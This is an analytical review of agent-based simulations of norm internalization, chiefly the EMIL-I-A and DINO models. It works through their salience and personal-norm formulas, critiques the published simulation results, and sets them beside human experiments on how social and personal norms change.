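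This can happen even in a house where the rule is in poor shape. Suppose that every day four housemates avoid meat and six eat it. Of the six, four pay nothing, one pays a silent fine and one receives a sanction. The housemates' cues cancel out exactly:

4 × 0.33 − 4 × 0.66 + 0.33 + 0.99 = 0

Two of the six violators pay, so the student puts the risk at 33% and complies. Only the student's own behaviour now affects salience, which reaches 1 on the sixth day. On the tenth day the student internalizes the rule, although most of the house ignores it and the student's only motive has been to avoid the fine. If *φ* were 2, internalization would take eleven days.

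In EMIL-I-A, an agent that obeys a norm out of fear can therefore come to internalize it, as long as the fear lasts for about ten decisions and the neighbours' cues are not too negative. The effect is strongest for agents with few neighbours, because more neighbours add more cues while the weight of the agent's own act stays the same.

Something similar may happen in people. Parents often insist on good manners in the hope that a child will eventually want to be polite. But a student who skips a burger only because of the fine has learned nothing new about how much the house values the rule. In 2010, Andrighetto and colleagues justified their weights by saying that cues closely tied to normative motives should count for more than cues that may reflect self-interest. By that standard, complying out of fear should count for much less than 0.99.

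The Valencia experiment gives little support to the idea either, since contributions in the punishment-only groups ended lower than they began. This is weak evidence against the mechanism, because many of those students contributed little to begin with.

The program could avoid the problem by checking which belief the agent's goal depended on and giving the full weight only if the agent complied because of the norm itself. An agent that had so far complied only out of fear would then depend entirely on its neighbours to raise the norm's salience.

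### Dropping a norm

After internalizing a norm, the agent continues to update its salience. De-internalization returns the agent to calculating, and again there are two conditions:

- The norm's salience has fallen to 0.
- Another norm for exactly the same type of interaction has a higher salience.

Villatoro and colleagues chose these conditions so that an agent with two similarly salient norms would not keep switching between them. They say laboratory experiments should test the conditions.

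The agent's own compliance now delays the change, because each act of compliance adds 0.99 to the total. If the student has internalized the rule and five of the ten housemates start eating meat without paying, salience falls by 0.066 a day and reaches 0 in 16 days. If only four do, salience does not fall.

Treating the cues as proportions would make the norm even harder to drop. Even if all ten housemates ate meat without punishment, they would contribute only −0.66, which would not outweigh the student's own +0.99, so an agent that complied at every step could never de-internalize the norm. EMIL-I-A agents do drop norms in the 2015 simulations, which suggests that the program either uses counts or does not register the agent's own act at every step.

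Because an agent drops a norm only when a rival norm is more salient, it can keep following a norm that nobody else follows. If all ten housemates eat meat and nobody objects, the vegetarian norm's salience drops from 1 to 0 in two days, but the student stays vegetarian indefinitely because no other rule about meat has replaced it. Elsewhere, Villatoro and colleagues write more loosely that an agent de-internalizes a norm once its salience falls below a certain threshold, and that agents stop complying with norms that decay. Under the stated rule, neither is true unless a rival norm exists.

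The stated rule probably reflects the simulation it was written for. The agents there have two norms about sharing services, so one can always replace the other. Most norms have no such replacement, so a general-purpose agent needs another way to drop them, such as returning to calculation when a norm's salience has been at 0 for some time.

The agent should also drop the goal as soon as it stops believing in the norm, however salient the norm had been. EMIL-I-A's decision procedure checks a yes-or-no value for whether the agent has internalized the norm, but neither condition for changing that value includes the belief. A programmer could fix this by having the program delete the goal whenever the agent loses the belief.

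### Making exceptions in an emergency

Sometimes an agent should break a norm without giving it up, as when a driver at a red light has to make way for an ambulance. EMIL-I-A has a separate module for such urgent events. The programmer sets a salience for each event in advance, and the agent responds to the event if its salience is higher than the norm's. Otherwise it follows the norm. Villatoro and colleagues admit that setting these values in advance is a shortcut and that agents should learn them.

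*Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies* (Villatoro Segura, 2011), the doctoral thesis that introduced the module, treats ties differently and has the agent break the norm if the two values are equal. A norm has a salience of 1 when the agent internalizes it. If urgent events use the same scale, none of them can exceed 1. A siren with a salience of 1 could then make a driver who had just internalized the red-light rule break it under the thesis version, but no siren could under the 2015 wording.

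Exceptions also weaken the norm. When a driver crosses on red to make way for an ambulance, other agents count an unpunished violation. This weakens the norm by 0.66, which cancels out two acts of compliance. Villatoro and colleagues found that their agents cope with emergencies only if they are rare. When emergencies are frequent, agents infer that the norm is losing importance, so drivers near a hospital might stop respecting red lights. People avoid this mistake because they can hear the siren too. An EMIL-I-A agent could avoid it by checking for an urgent event before counting a violation.

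### Which level of internalization is this?

Villatoro and colleagues intend EMIL-I-A to cover only the internalized normative goal. A driver with such a goal should still be able to weigh the red-light rule against getting an injured passenger to hospital, but EMIL-I-A makes no such comparison after internalization. Its driver would run the light only if a programmer had listed injured passengers as an urgent event.

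This makes the agent more rigid than its designers intended. They object to Epstein's picture of internalization as thoughtless conformity, because people will run out of a burning house half-dressed. An EMIL-I-A agent would do so only if fire were on its list. In the thesis, Villatoro Segura acknowledges that treating compliance as either automatic or the result of a decision is a simplification, and says a fuller model should include the steps in between.

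Skipping the decision may not save much work. The agent still observes its neighbours and updates salience at every step. It no longer calculates the costs and benefits of complying, but in this program that calculation mostly consists of comparing the estimated risk with 30%. Villatoro and colleagues write that internalization substantially reduces computation, but later say they cannot claim from their experiments that it saves time.

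### What code for the missing levels would need

To separate the three levels, a program would have to store more than one yes-or-no value for each norm. The table outlines one way to do this.

| Level | What the agent would store | What would start it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalized normative goal | A goal linked only to the belief in the norm | High salience, not counting compliance out of fear | Losing the belief in the norm |
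| Internalized goal | The effects of complying, and which of its other goals they serve | Noticing that compliance serves another goal | Losing that other goal, or finding that compliance no longer serves it |
| Automated compliance | The strength of the link between a cue and an action | Repeating the action after the same cue | A new setting, or repeated interruptions |

The internalized normative goal would require the smallest change. The agent would still weigh its goals against each other but would leave out the expected penalty. It could then break a rule to help an injured passenger without needing a list of emergencies.

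An internalized goal would need a second link besides the one to the norm. For instance, a student's goal of avoiding meat might also be linked to the belief that this saves money. If the student's house dropped its rule against meat, the program would delete the link to the norm but keep the goal because the other link remained.

To comply with a norm automatically, an agent would need a record of how often an action had followed a particular cue, whatever the reason for the action. If the link between cue and action was strong, the agent would act without deciding to, but it would also need a way to interrupt the action and return to whatever goal it had for complying.

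Villatoro and colleagues plan to model internalization as a continuum from deliberate to automatic action. A single continuum would still combine why an agent complies with how automatically it complies. EMIL-I-A already has the parts needed to separate the two. Salience could determine when compliance stops depending on penalties, and the count of repeated decisions could determine when the agent stops deliberating.

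## What happens in simulated societies of internalizing agents?

The main expected benefit of internalization for a society is that a norm will survive when enforcement weakens. EMIL-I-A's designers ran two simulations with this in mind. The first, from 2010, is a game in which agents can cooperate or take advantage of each other. The second, from 2015, is a market in which agents share computing services and must choose between two norms.

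### When punishment stops

Andrighetto and colleagues had 100 agents play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. At each step, the program paired agents at random, and every agent could meet and observe every other. After the game, a player could give up 1 unit to make a defecting partner lose 4. Agents that rated the norm of cooperation as salient enough also told the defector about the norm, which turned the punishment into a sanction.

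Ten of the agents were educators, which knew the norm from the start and sent messages about it. The other 90 were internalizers and payoff learners in varying proportions. A payoff learner knows nothing about norms and repeats whatever has earned it the most. At first, an internalizer estimates the risk of a penalty and cooperates if the risk is above 30%, but it stops calculating once it has internalized the norm. Each result is an average over 25 runs.

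To vary enforcement, the researchers sometimes blocked penalties that agents had decided to impose. The chance that a penalty went through followed one of five schedules:

- It stayed constant.
- It rose steadily.
- It fell steadily.
- It dropped from 1 to 0 at a set moment.
- It jumped from 0 to 1 at a set moment.

When the chance of punishment fell steadily, cooperation lasted longer in populations with more internalizers. At first everyone had a reason to cooperate, but as penalties became rarer, the payoff learners began to defect. Each unpunished defection lowered the norm's salience for the agents that saw it. With many payoff learners, salience fell fast and the internalizers went back to calculating whether to cooperate.

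The clearest test is the sudden drop, in which every penalty took effect until step 600 and none did afterward. Cooperation remained stable in populations with many internalizers but not in those with few. Internalizers also kept the norm longer when there were more of them.

However, the internalizers needed about 600 steps to internalize the norm, and enforcement ended just as they finished. If it had ended at step 300, most of them would presumably still have been calculating, and cooperation should have collapsed even in a population full of internalizers. A run with this earlier cutoff would show whether cooperation lasts because agents have internalized the norm or for some other reason, such as a slow decline in their estimate of the risk.

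A second difficulty is that the population always had 100 members, so every added internalizer replaced a payoff learner. Adding internalizers therefore also removed agents that were likely to defect, and replacing those agents with any that defected less would have produced some of the extra stability.

Andrighetto and colleagues take up Axelrod's question of how many people must internalize a norm for it to remain stable, but they do not give a number. Their weights for the salience cues allow a rough answer. Suppose that penalties have stopped, all *N* payoff learners defect and everyone else cooperates. For an internalizer observing 99 others, salience then changes in proportion to

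0.99 + 0.33 × (99 − *N*) − 0.66 × *N* = 33.66 − 0.99*N*

This is zero when *N* is 34, so the norm should last indefinitely with up to 34 payoff learners and decay with more. If all ten educators also sent a message at every step and everyone noticed, the limit would rise to 44. Beyond the limit, the decline would reinforce itself, because an internalizer that returns to calculating finds that defecting carries no penalty and becomes another defector. The published results are consistent with this prediction, but only runs with populations just above and below the limit could confirm it.

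Populations with more internalizers also needed fewer penalties, at least under the rising schedule, for which the paper reports the numbers. Each penalty destroys a combined 5 units for the two agents involved, so the society loses less when there are fewer penalties.

Andrighetto and colleagues argue that the best society would include some dissenters, even though they can threaten good norms, because internalizers need other agents to make them reconsider. If everyone complies automatically, nobody violates the norm, its salience stays high and no agent has a reason to go back to calculating whether to comply. Internalizers do choose a random action about once in 200 steps, but a population of 100 would produce less than one defection per step. A useless or harmful norm could therefore last forever in a society made up only of internalizers.

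The study describes a third type of agent, which knows the norm and the risk of a penalty but can never internalize the norm. These norm-aware agents are the natural comparison for internalizers. Andrighetto and colleagues first say that they leave norm-aware agents out because internalizers behave the same way before they internalize, but one set of runs includes them alongside payoff learners and exactly ten internalizers. In these runs, the norm-aware agents defected once they estimated the risk of a penalty at below 30%, as their decision rule requires. The published results do not show what would happen if norm-aware agents gained the ability to internalize and nothing else changed, because the number of internalizers stays at ten.

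### A market with two norms

The 2015 simulation has 50 agents and runs for 20,000 steps. Agents need services such as storage or calculation time, and find providers through a central directory. Service quality falls when a provider takes on more clients than it can serve well. Providing a service keeps an agent busy for a while, so a purely self-interested agent uses other agents' services and never offers its own.

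The sharing norm requires a provider to share whenever another agent asks, while the quality norm requires it to share only while it can still offer good service. A provider with spare capacity can satisfy both by sharing, but one that is already full has to break one of them. Agents observe only their direct neighbours in a network where a few agents have many links and most have few.

In the first experiment, all 50 agents were internalizers that already knew both norms and gave each a salience of 0.9. The designers varied how many clients a provider could serve well and how good a service the agents needed.

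| Clients a provider can serve well | Quality that agents need | What the agents internalized |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Low | The sharing norm |
| 3 | Low | The sharing norm, but more slowly |
| 3 | High | The quality norm, but generally not in a majority of agents |
| Unlimited until step 2,000, then falling from 20 to 1 | High | The sharing norm, which the quality norm slowly replaced after step 8,000 |
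| Unlimited until step 2,000, then 3 | High, then low from step 5,000 and high again from step 15,000 | The sharing norm, then the quality norm, then each of them again |

The designers conclude that their agents adapt to sudden changes and select the correct norm. The last two rows support this conclusion, but the third supports it only weakly, because the quality norm suited those conditions and most agents generally failed to internalize it. The designers explain that providers with spare capacity obey both norms when they share, which keeps the sharing norm salient. They add that a clearer test would need two norms that do not overlap in this way.

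The schedule in the last row is uncertain. Villatoro Segura's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the experiment, gives two contradictory schedules. In the main text, agents need high quality at the start and low quality between steps 5,000 and 15,000. The figure's caption reverses the two. The main text fits the reported results better, because agents that accepted poor service would have had little reason to turn to the quality norm at step 2,000.

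These agents changed norms although all of them were internalizers, which seems to conflict with the 2010 conclusion that a society needs dissenters. The likely explanation is that an overloaded provider in the market breaks one of the two norms whatever it does, so agents keep seeing evidence against one norm or the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone can cooperate all the time, so no such evidence appears. A society of internalizers can apparently revise its norms when perfect compliance is impossible.

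### Where a norm has to start

Another experiment varied how many of the 50 internalizers knew the norms at the start. When none did, no agent ever recognized either norm. When 10% did, the others came to recognize and internalize both norms as conditions changed. The norms were more salient during the first 2,000 steps when more agents knew them at the start, but from about step 5,000 the initial number made no difference.

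The result for zero initial norm holders follows from the design, because an EMIL-I-A agent recognizes a norm only after another agent explicitly mentions it, and an agent that knows no norms cannot mention one. The finding that five initial holders were enough for the norm to spread is more informative. The simulation shows how a norm spreads from five agents to fifty, but not how the first five might have come up with it.

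Villatoro Segura also tested where in the network these first agents should be, expecting well-connected ones to spread a norm best because more agents can see them. Instead, average salience rose most when the first agents had the fewest links.

The salience formula can explain this. Suppose a well-connected knower has 20 neighbours, ten of which violate the norm, and can sanction only one of them per step. Its own compliance and the sanction add 0.99 each, the ten compliant neighbours add 3.30, and the nine unpunished violators subtract 5.94. The total is −0.66, so the norm gradually becomes less salient to the agent, which becomes less inclined to enforce it. A knower with a single neighbour can sanction that neighbour's only violation. Its total is +1.98, so the norm becomes more salient to it.

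Villatoro Segura concludes that policymakers need not persuade the most connected members of a society first. This conclusion depends on agents becoming discouraged by violations they cannot punish. But in 2011, Villatoro and colleagues reported that cooperation spread faster in a similar type of network when the agents that first knew the norm had more connections. The agents in that study played the prisoner's dilemma and could not internalize norms, so the best agents to start with may depend on the game or on how agents make decisions.

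Different norms can also take hold in different parts of one society. In one simulation, 60 internalizers formed a ring, each with six neighbours. In two opposite quarters, providers had unlimited capacity and agents accepted low quality. In the other two, capacity was limited and agents needed high quality. The sharing norm took hold in the first pair of quarters and the quality norm in the second. This is to be expected, since the agents judge salience by what their neighbours do, but it shows that the design does not force a whole population into a single norm. That would be a drawback in a society whose members face different conditions.

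### Emergencies that wear a norm down

Some requests in the market are urgent. In the designers' example, an agent writing a scientific paper discovers the day before the deadline that it has to rerun some simulations. It asks its peers for computing time, and they can make it wait its turn or make an exception. Internalizers successfully made exceptions when the program marked a request as urgent. But frequent exceptions eroded the norm until agents went back to calculating, and the designers do not say how frequent the exceptions had to be for this to happen.

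The overlap between the two norms probably made the problem worse. In an emergency, the provider shares a service of any quality, which breaks the quality norm but complies with the sharing norm. Each exception therefore lowers the salience of the quality norm and raises that of the sharing norm. Emergencies do the most damage in this situation because an EMIL-I-A agent drops a norm only for a more salient competing norm. The result may not apply to norms without a competing norm, such as the red-light rule.

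### Do internalizers beat payoff learners?

For their main comparison in the market, the designers replaced payoff learners with internalizers, ten at a time, under the changing conditions in the last row of the table. The more internalizers there were, the more often agents received a service of the quality they had asked for. Villatoro Segura reports that in the earlier version of the experiment, 45% of transactions failed in a society of payoff learners and 22.9% in a society of internalizers.

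A payoff learner estimates the value of each action from experience. After trying an action, it updates the estimate as follows, where *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns:

new estimate = (1 − *r*) × old estimate + *r* × latest payoff

It then chooses the action with the highest estimate, but a quarter of the time it picks at random. Payoff learners never penalize anyone, because penalizing others lowers their own payoff and brings no immediate benefit. In a society of only payoff learners, nobody is penalized for refusing to share, so they learn to refuse.

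This makes the 45% figure puzzling. If payoff learners shared only when they picked at random, at least 75% of requests to available providers should fail. Either they shared much more often than Villatoro Segura's explanation implies, or the percentage includes requests that count as neither refused nor badly served. The ranking of the two societies may still be right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

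It is also unclear what causes the gap, because the two types of agent differ in many ways besides internalization:

- The internalizers knew both norms from the start, while the payoff learners never learned that norms existed.
- The internalizers penalized violators and ignored what this cost them. The designers chose this deliberately, since an agent that counted the cost might never penalize anyone.
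- The payoff learners made a quarter of their choices at random, which made it harder for them to settle on any strategy.
- The internalizers were easier to deter, even before they had internalized anything.

The last difference is visible in the thesis's pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps. If an internalizer puts the risk of a penalty at 30% or more, it subtracts the whole penalty from the value of refusing to share, rather than the penalty multiplied by its probability. Refusing is worth 3 units and sharing is worth 0, so a penalty of 4 units lowers the value of refusing to −1, and the agent shares. An agent that multiplied would refuse until 3 − 4*p* fell to zero, which happens at a risk *p* of 75%. Between 30% and 75%, an internalizer therefore shares where a careful self-interested agent would refuse.

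The comparison shows that a society does better with agents that know its norms, respond to mild enforcement and enforce the norms to their own disadvantage. This result is useful, but we learn little from it about internalization. The designers themselves explain that internalizers have recognized a norm and formed a goal of complying with it, but an agent could do both and still take penalties into account every time.

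The measure of success also favours internalizers. It counts how many agents received the service they wanted but does not subtract what agents lose through penalties. A society could do well on this measure even if policing each other used up much of what its members gained.

### Runs that would isolate internalization

Neither Villatoro Segura's thesis nor the 2015 study compares EMIL-I-A agents with agents that differ only in being unable to internalize norms. The thesis defines such agents for the market, but the 2015 study does not include them.

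In the 2011 simulation by Villatoro and colleagues, a norm's salience influenced agents' decisions, but no agent could internalize a norm. At step 5,000, the researchers added agents that always tried to take advantage of others. Cooperation remained high with up to 200 newcomers where agents had used sanctions, which combine punishment with a message, but 100 newcomers were enough to destroy it where agents had used punishment alone. A salient norm can therefore protect cooperation against a shock even if no agent has internalized it.

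These agents also needed few penalties. Societies that used sanctions imposed about 1.6 penalties of all kinds per step, compared with 4.9 in societies that could only punish. The drop in penalties that Andrighetto and colleagues found among internalizers is therefore not unique to internalization.

The table lists runs that would separate the possible causes. Each changes one feature of the existing simulations.

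| Change to the simulation | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Payoff learners explore 1% of the time instead of 25% | How much of their failure comes from random choices |
| A few fixed punishers join a society of payoff learners | Whether enforcement alone would make them share |
| EMIL-I-A agents cannot internalize | What internalization adds to knowing and enforcing a norm |
| EMIL-I-A agents cannot internalize, but salience affects their decisions | Whether a salient norm is enough to keep agents complying |
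| EMIL-I-A agents count the cost of penalizing others | Whether the society still enforces its norms |
| Penalties stop at step 300 or step 1,200 instead of 600 | Whether agents must finish internalizing before enforcement ends |

The third run is the most important, and its result should depend on the setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that cannot internalize should defect soon after penalties stop, while internalizers should keep cooperating. Enforcement never stops in the market, so the two types might perform about equally there. Agents without internalization might even adapt faster, since they could follow a new norm as soon as it became more salient than the old one, while an internalizer cannot switch until the old norm's salience falls to zero.

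The designers did not test whether internalization saves computing time. A further run could test this by counting the cost-benefit calculations and recording how long each type of agent takes to act, including the time internalizers spend updating salience.

*The Role of Norm Internalizers in Mixed Populations* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2013), a book chapter by the same group, tests EMIL-I-A in unpredictable, changing conditions. It also describes a simulated Wikipedia in which agents with the older EMIL-A design develop a new norm, and compares the results with a survey about the real Wikipedia. A similar comparison for internalization would be valuable, because the 2010 and 2015 simulations have no matching human data. They show what follows from the designers' assumptions, but not whether people internalize norms this way.

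Independent replication would matter too. *Appearances can be deceiving* describes an attempt to reproduce Axelrod's influential 1986 simulation of how norms spread and survive. Running the model for longer, slightly changing some parameters or replacing arbitrary assumptions could reverse the results. EMIL-I-A's simulations also depend on numbers that the designers had to choose, such as the 30% risk threshold and the ten repeated decisions. Averaging over 25 runs reduces the effect of chance, but it does not test whether the results would hold with a threshold of 20% or 50%.

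## Can internalization be modelled as slow learning of a personal norm?

*Conditions and Effects of Norm Internalization* (Batzke and Ernst, 2023) describes a simulation called DINO (Dynamics of Internalization and Dissemination of Norms), in which agents internalize a norm by gradually coming to approve of it. An EMIL-I-A agent instead switches from calculating to complying at a definite moment, when its salience estimate and its count of repeated decisions reach their thresholds. Batzke and Ernst later tested some of DINO's assumptions on people, but no one has yet tested EMIL-I-A's thresholds this way.

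### What a personal norm is

DINO models changes in an agent's personal norm, which is the agent's own belief about what behaviour is appropriate. The concept comes mainly from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who used it in the 1970s to explain why people help others. In Schwartz's norm activation model, a personal norm affects behaviour only when a situation activates it, for example when someone notices that another person needs help and feels responsible for giving it. The model does not explain how a personal norm changes, and DINO tries to add that explanation.

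A personal norm differs from a normative belief. The student in the meat-free house may know that the rule exists, that the housemates follow it and that they disapprove of anyone who doesn't, and still see nothing wrong with eating meat. Batzke and Ernst call a person's beliefs about what others do and approve of "social norms", but "perceived norms" is clearer here because these beliefs can be mistaken. The personal norm is the student's own judgement of whether eating meat is wrong. It is close to the endorsement that self-determination theory requires and that EMIL-A cannot represent.

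### How it enters a decision

A DINO agent's perceived norms, goals and habits all influence how strongly it intends to perform each available action, and agents differ from one another in these motives. The personal norm then multiplies the intention. Batzke (2023), in *DINO model*, gives the rule for version 1.1 of the program. A personal norm *p* lies between 0 (complete disapproval) and 2 (complete approval), and the multiplier is

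*p*, if *p* is above 1
1 / (2 − *p*), if *p* is 1 or below

The multiplier therefore ranges from 0.5 to 2. At most, a personal norm can halve or double an intention, and at *p* = 1 it has no effect. Suppose the student is choosing lunch, and all the other motives together favour the burger:

| | Lentils | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Intention from other motives | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Personal norm | 1.5 | 0.5 |
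| Multiplier | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Final intention | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The student's own view of eating meat reverses the choice. The formula also makes approval and disapproval symmetrical, since a norm of 1.5 multiplies an intention by 3/2 and a norm of 0.5 multiplies it by 2/3. Before version 1.1, the program used the raw value of *p*, so complete disapproval would have reduced an intention to zero, while complete approval only doubled it. Batzke and Ernst published their results in January 2023, before the correction in August.

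With the strongest possible norms on both sides, the multipliers shift the balance between two actions by a factor of four. If the student's other motives favour the burger by five to one, for example 0.5 to 0.1, the final intentions are 0.25 for the burger and 0.20 for the alternative, so the student eats the burger despite strongly disapproving of it. People often act against norms they have internalized, and Batzke and Ernst (2022) built an earlier model specifically to explain why, in *Explaining and Resolving Norm-Behavior Inconsistencies*.

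A drawback of multiplication is that a personal norm in DINO can strengthen existing motives but cannot replace them. If an agent has no other motive for an action, its intention is zero, and doubling it still gives zero. Aronfreed's definition requires an agent to keep complying once external rewards and penalties are gone. A DINO agent does so only if it still has another motive, such as a habit or a goal of its own. EMIL-I-A's agents need no such motive once they have internalized a norm.

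An agent can also hold several personal norms and approve of some while disapproving of others. The student might have a value of 1.6 for avoiding meat and 0.7 for labelling food. The value of 0.7 gives a multiplier of about 0.77, so the student is less willing to label food than a newcomer with no opinion. In EMIL-I-A, an agent can regard a norm as unimportant to the group, but it cannot reject a norm that it recognizes the group cares deeply about. DINO also allows an agent to approve of two conflicting norms. If the two approvals are equally strong, they do not change the balance between the actions.

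### Two speeds of learning

Perceived norms change quickly in DINO because they depend only on observation. A student who visits a friend and finds everyone eating steak knows at once what is acceptable there. The visit needn't change the student's own opinion of meat. Batzke and Ernst assume that a personal norm depends on experience from many situations and on how the individual evaluates it, so the norm changes in small steps.

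In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the model's agents generally internalized norms more readily when they played with cooperative partners. Batzke (2024) adds in *Dynamics of Norms in Decision-Making* that agents could come to approve of cooperation even if their motives favoured defection from the start. A design in which every norm must first fit an agent's existing goals would not produce such agents.

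Internalization also encouraged agents to comply, as expected when the program multiplies intentions by approval. Its effects on stability and equality are less predictable. Batzke's dissertation describes conditions under which behaviour is stable or unstable and payoffs are equal or unequal, and the multiplier may explain why. A norm that supports an agent's strongest motive widens the gap between the agent's intentions, so it takes a large change in the partners' behaviour to make the agent switch. A norm that opposes the strongest motive can make the intentions nearly equal, so a small change is enough. Three agents who all internalize cooperation earn the same payoff, but if only one does and the other two defect, they gain at its expense.

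### A concert with thin walls

Batzke and Ernst (2024), in *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms*, tested whether personal norms change more slowly than social norms in 365 German-speaking adults. Participants imagined they were pianists preparing for a concert in one of three adjoining practice rooms. Each day they could play loudly, which was better practice but disturbed the neighbours, or use headphones. Computer scripts controlled the two neighbours, but participants believed they were real people. Batzke and Ernst excluded another 31 people who had seen through the set-up or found the game extremely unreal.

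The game lasted 17 rounds, and the neighbours' behaviour depended on the group:

| Rounds | Cooperative group | Defective group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Neighbours cooperate | Neighbours defect |
| 6 | Mixed | Mixed |
| 7–9 | Neighbours defect | Neighbours cooperate |
| 10 | Mixed | Mixed |
| 11–14 | Neighbours cooperate | Neighbours defect |
| 15–17 | Mixed | Mixed |

Before the game and roughly after each phase, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 101 what the others did, what the others thought right, what they themselves ought to do and what the others ought to do. At the end, they also said on how many of the next five days they would use headphones.

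Perceived norms rose and fell with the neighbours' behaviour, and changed much more from one questionnaire to the next than personal norms did. Of the four ratings, only the personal norm, participants' view of what they themselves ought to do, predicted their plans for the next five days. The standardized coefficient was 0.58, so participants who scored one standard deviation higher on this rating planned to cooperate 0.58 standard deviations more.

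That figure probably overstates the influence of the norm. People like to see themselves as consistent, and participants reported their personal norm just after 17 rounds of choosing, so their behaviour may have produced the norm. For example, someone who had played loudly all week might conclude that playing loudly must be fine, and then plan to carry on.

Participants also asked more of their neighbours than of themselves. At the end, they rated what others ought to do at about 61 on average, and what they themselves ought to do at about 45. Castelfranchi's account, in which someone who adopts a norm wants everyone in the class to follow it, explains why people make demands on others but not why they demand less of themselves. In this experiment, the demands on others were also almost unrelated to behaviour.

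### The difference that did not last

If personal norms are learned slowly from experience, the cooperative group should have ended the game with more cooperative norms than the defective group. Its average for what participants themselves ought to do was 46.05, compared with 43.70 in the defective group, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.199). Personal norms instead drifted towards defection in both groups, by nearly two points per questionnaire.

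Slow learning could leave a gap too small to detect after 20 minutes. But there had been a clear gap after the first phase, of about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly nine points if answers varied then as much as they did at the end. Suppose that each cooperative round moves a personal norm up by one small step, each round of defection moves it down by one, and mixed rounds leave it alone. After the first phase, the cooperative group is five steps up. At the end it is

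5 − 3 + 4 = 6

steps up, and the defective group is six steps down. The gap should therefore have grown to about eleven points. The actual gap was 2.35, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so steady and symmetrical learning fits the data poorly.

Batzke and Ernst discuss several explanations. One, based on Schwartz's model, is that the first phase may have activated norms that participants already held, without changing them. Frustration with the game could then have deactivated those norms. Another is that bad experiences weigh more than good ones. Approval of cooperation in the cooperative group started to fall only after the neighbours first defected, and it did not recover when they cooperated again. Participants may also have become bored with a game about practising the piano.

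Batzke favoured the second explanation and added a negativity bias to DINO, which makes it harder for agents to internalize approval of cooperation than approval of defection. The bias explains the drift, but it explains the lack of a gap between the groups less well. Participants in the defective group had faced nine rounds of defection and those in the cooperative group only three, so the defective group's norms should have fallen further. To explain why they didn't, the bias would have to be strongest for the first few betrayals, with later ones adding little. Batzke introduced the bias after comparing the model with these data, so only a new experiment can test it. Batzke and Ernst suggest including a group whose partners cooperate for longer or never defect.

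The result weakens the model's central assumption more than its other parts. Perceived norms changed more than personal norms, as DINO assumes, but that would also be true if personal norms had not changed at all. The assumption needs evidence that personal norms accumulate experience, and the experiment found no lasting effect of experience on them. The preregistered analysis also did not find that the group or a person's general cooperativeness predicted personal norms. Both did in an exploratory analysis that also included perceived norms, but the strongest predictor there was what participants thought the others believed about them. A person's own standards may depend more on whether they think others see them as someone who uses headphones than on what they observe people doing in general.

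Participants in the cooperative group planned to cooperate more over the next five days, by almost half a standard deviation (0.47). Personal norms can explain very little of this. The groups' norms differed by 0.09 of a standard deviation, which at a coefficient of 0.58 would produce a difference in behaviour of only about 0.05. Habit, which DINO already includes, may explain some of the rest, but the experiment did not measure it separately.

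### Thirty-five days with a shared resource

A longer experiment gives personal norms more time to change. *Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs* (Tverskoi, Guido and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people in Spain played one round a day for 35 days. Each day, participants joined a new group of six and received 30 points, which they could put into extracting a shared resource or keep in a safe account. The group did best if everyone put in 14 points, but purely self-interested players would each end up putting in 24. Participants also stated how much they thought one should extract, what they thought others considered right and what they expected others to do. In one version, they saw a daily message that 14 points would be best for the group.

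The analysis builds on a framework from Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*. A person's action is a weighted average:

action = *B*₀ × most profitable action + *B*₁ × personal norm + *B*₂ × what others think right + *B*₃ × what others will do + *B*₄ × what an authority recommends

Personal norms and expectations of what others would do had larger weights than money and what others thought right. Personal norms were also important in the piano experiment, but perceived norms added nothing there once personal norms were in the analysis. In this framework, a personal norm has its own additive effect on the action, so unlike the multiplier in DINO, it can influence someone who has no other reason to hold back.

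After each round, the personal norm moves towards what the person has just done, what the rest of the group did and any message from the authority. Over the 35 days, personal norms became less cooperative, as they did in the piano experiment, but they did not lag behind. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues repeated the game in China in *Co-evolution of behavior and beliefs in social dilemmas* and fitted a curve to the average of each belief. The table shows roughly how many days each average took to move halfway to its final value in the games without messages.

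| Belief | Spain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Personal norm | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| What others think right | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| What others will do | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Personal norms settled fastest in the resource game. This seems to contradict DINO, but the two experiments measure different things. The piano game repeatedly reversed the neighbours' behaviour and measured how far each belief moved in response. In the resource game, extraction rose slowly for weeks and expectations of others rose with it, while personal norms settled early at a lower level. In Spain, personal norms settled at 17.4 points, compared with 21.0 for expectations and 21.6 for actual extraction.

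A slow learner's personal norm should still be changing after its surroundings have settled. These participants did the opposite, which looks more like resistance than slowness. Some never changed their personal norm, and Gavrilets and colleagues call such people stubborn. If everyone's beliefs were flexible, the framework predicts that personal norms would eventually converge with behaviour in the games without messages. Stubborn participants keep the average from fully converging, however long the game lasts. A model that gives everyone a slow learning rate would therefore predict too much change in the long run.

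### A number or a set of levels?

DINO represents the degree of internalization as a position on a scale, while EMIL-I-A has three levels, distinguished by what a goal depends on. A scale better represents a norm that an agent holds half-heartedly, and researchers can compare its values directly with people's answers on a slider. It can also represent disapproval, unlike the three levels. DINO treats habit as a separate influence, so an agent can act out of habit without approving of what it does.

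The number does not record why the agent approves. Two students might both have a personal norm of 1.8 for avoiding meat, one because they respect the house rule and the other because meat now disgusts them. From the value alone, we could not predict which student would eat meat again if the house repealed the rule. A programmer could keep the number for the strength of the norm and add a link to the belief that supports it, as in a relativized goal.

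One number may not be enough even to measure strength. The resource game separates what a person thinks is right from how much weight this view has in the person's decisions. The daily message had a strong effect on personal norms but greatly reduced their weight. Gavrilets and colleagues found that the people whose norms the message influenced most thought it right to extract close to the recommended 14 points, but gave this view less weight in their decisions than other participants gave theirs. As a result, the two groups extracted similar amounts. In Spain, average extraction ended at 21.7 points with the message and 21.6 without it. Their stated norms would suggest that the people most influenced had internalized the message, but the weight seems the better measure of internalization, and a questionnaire about what is right would not measure it.

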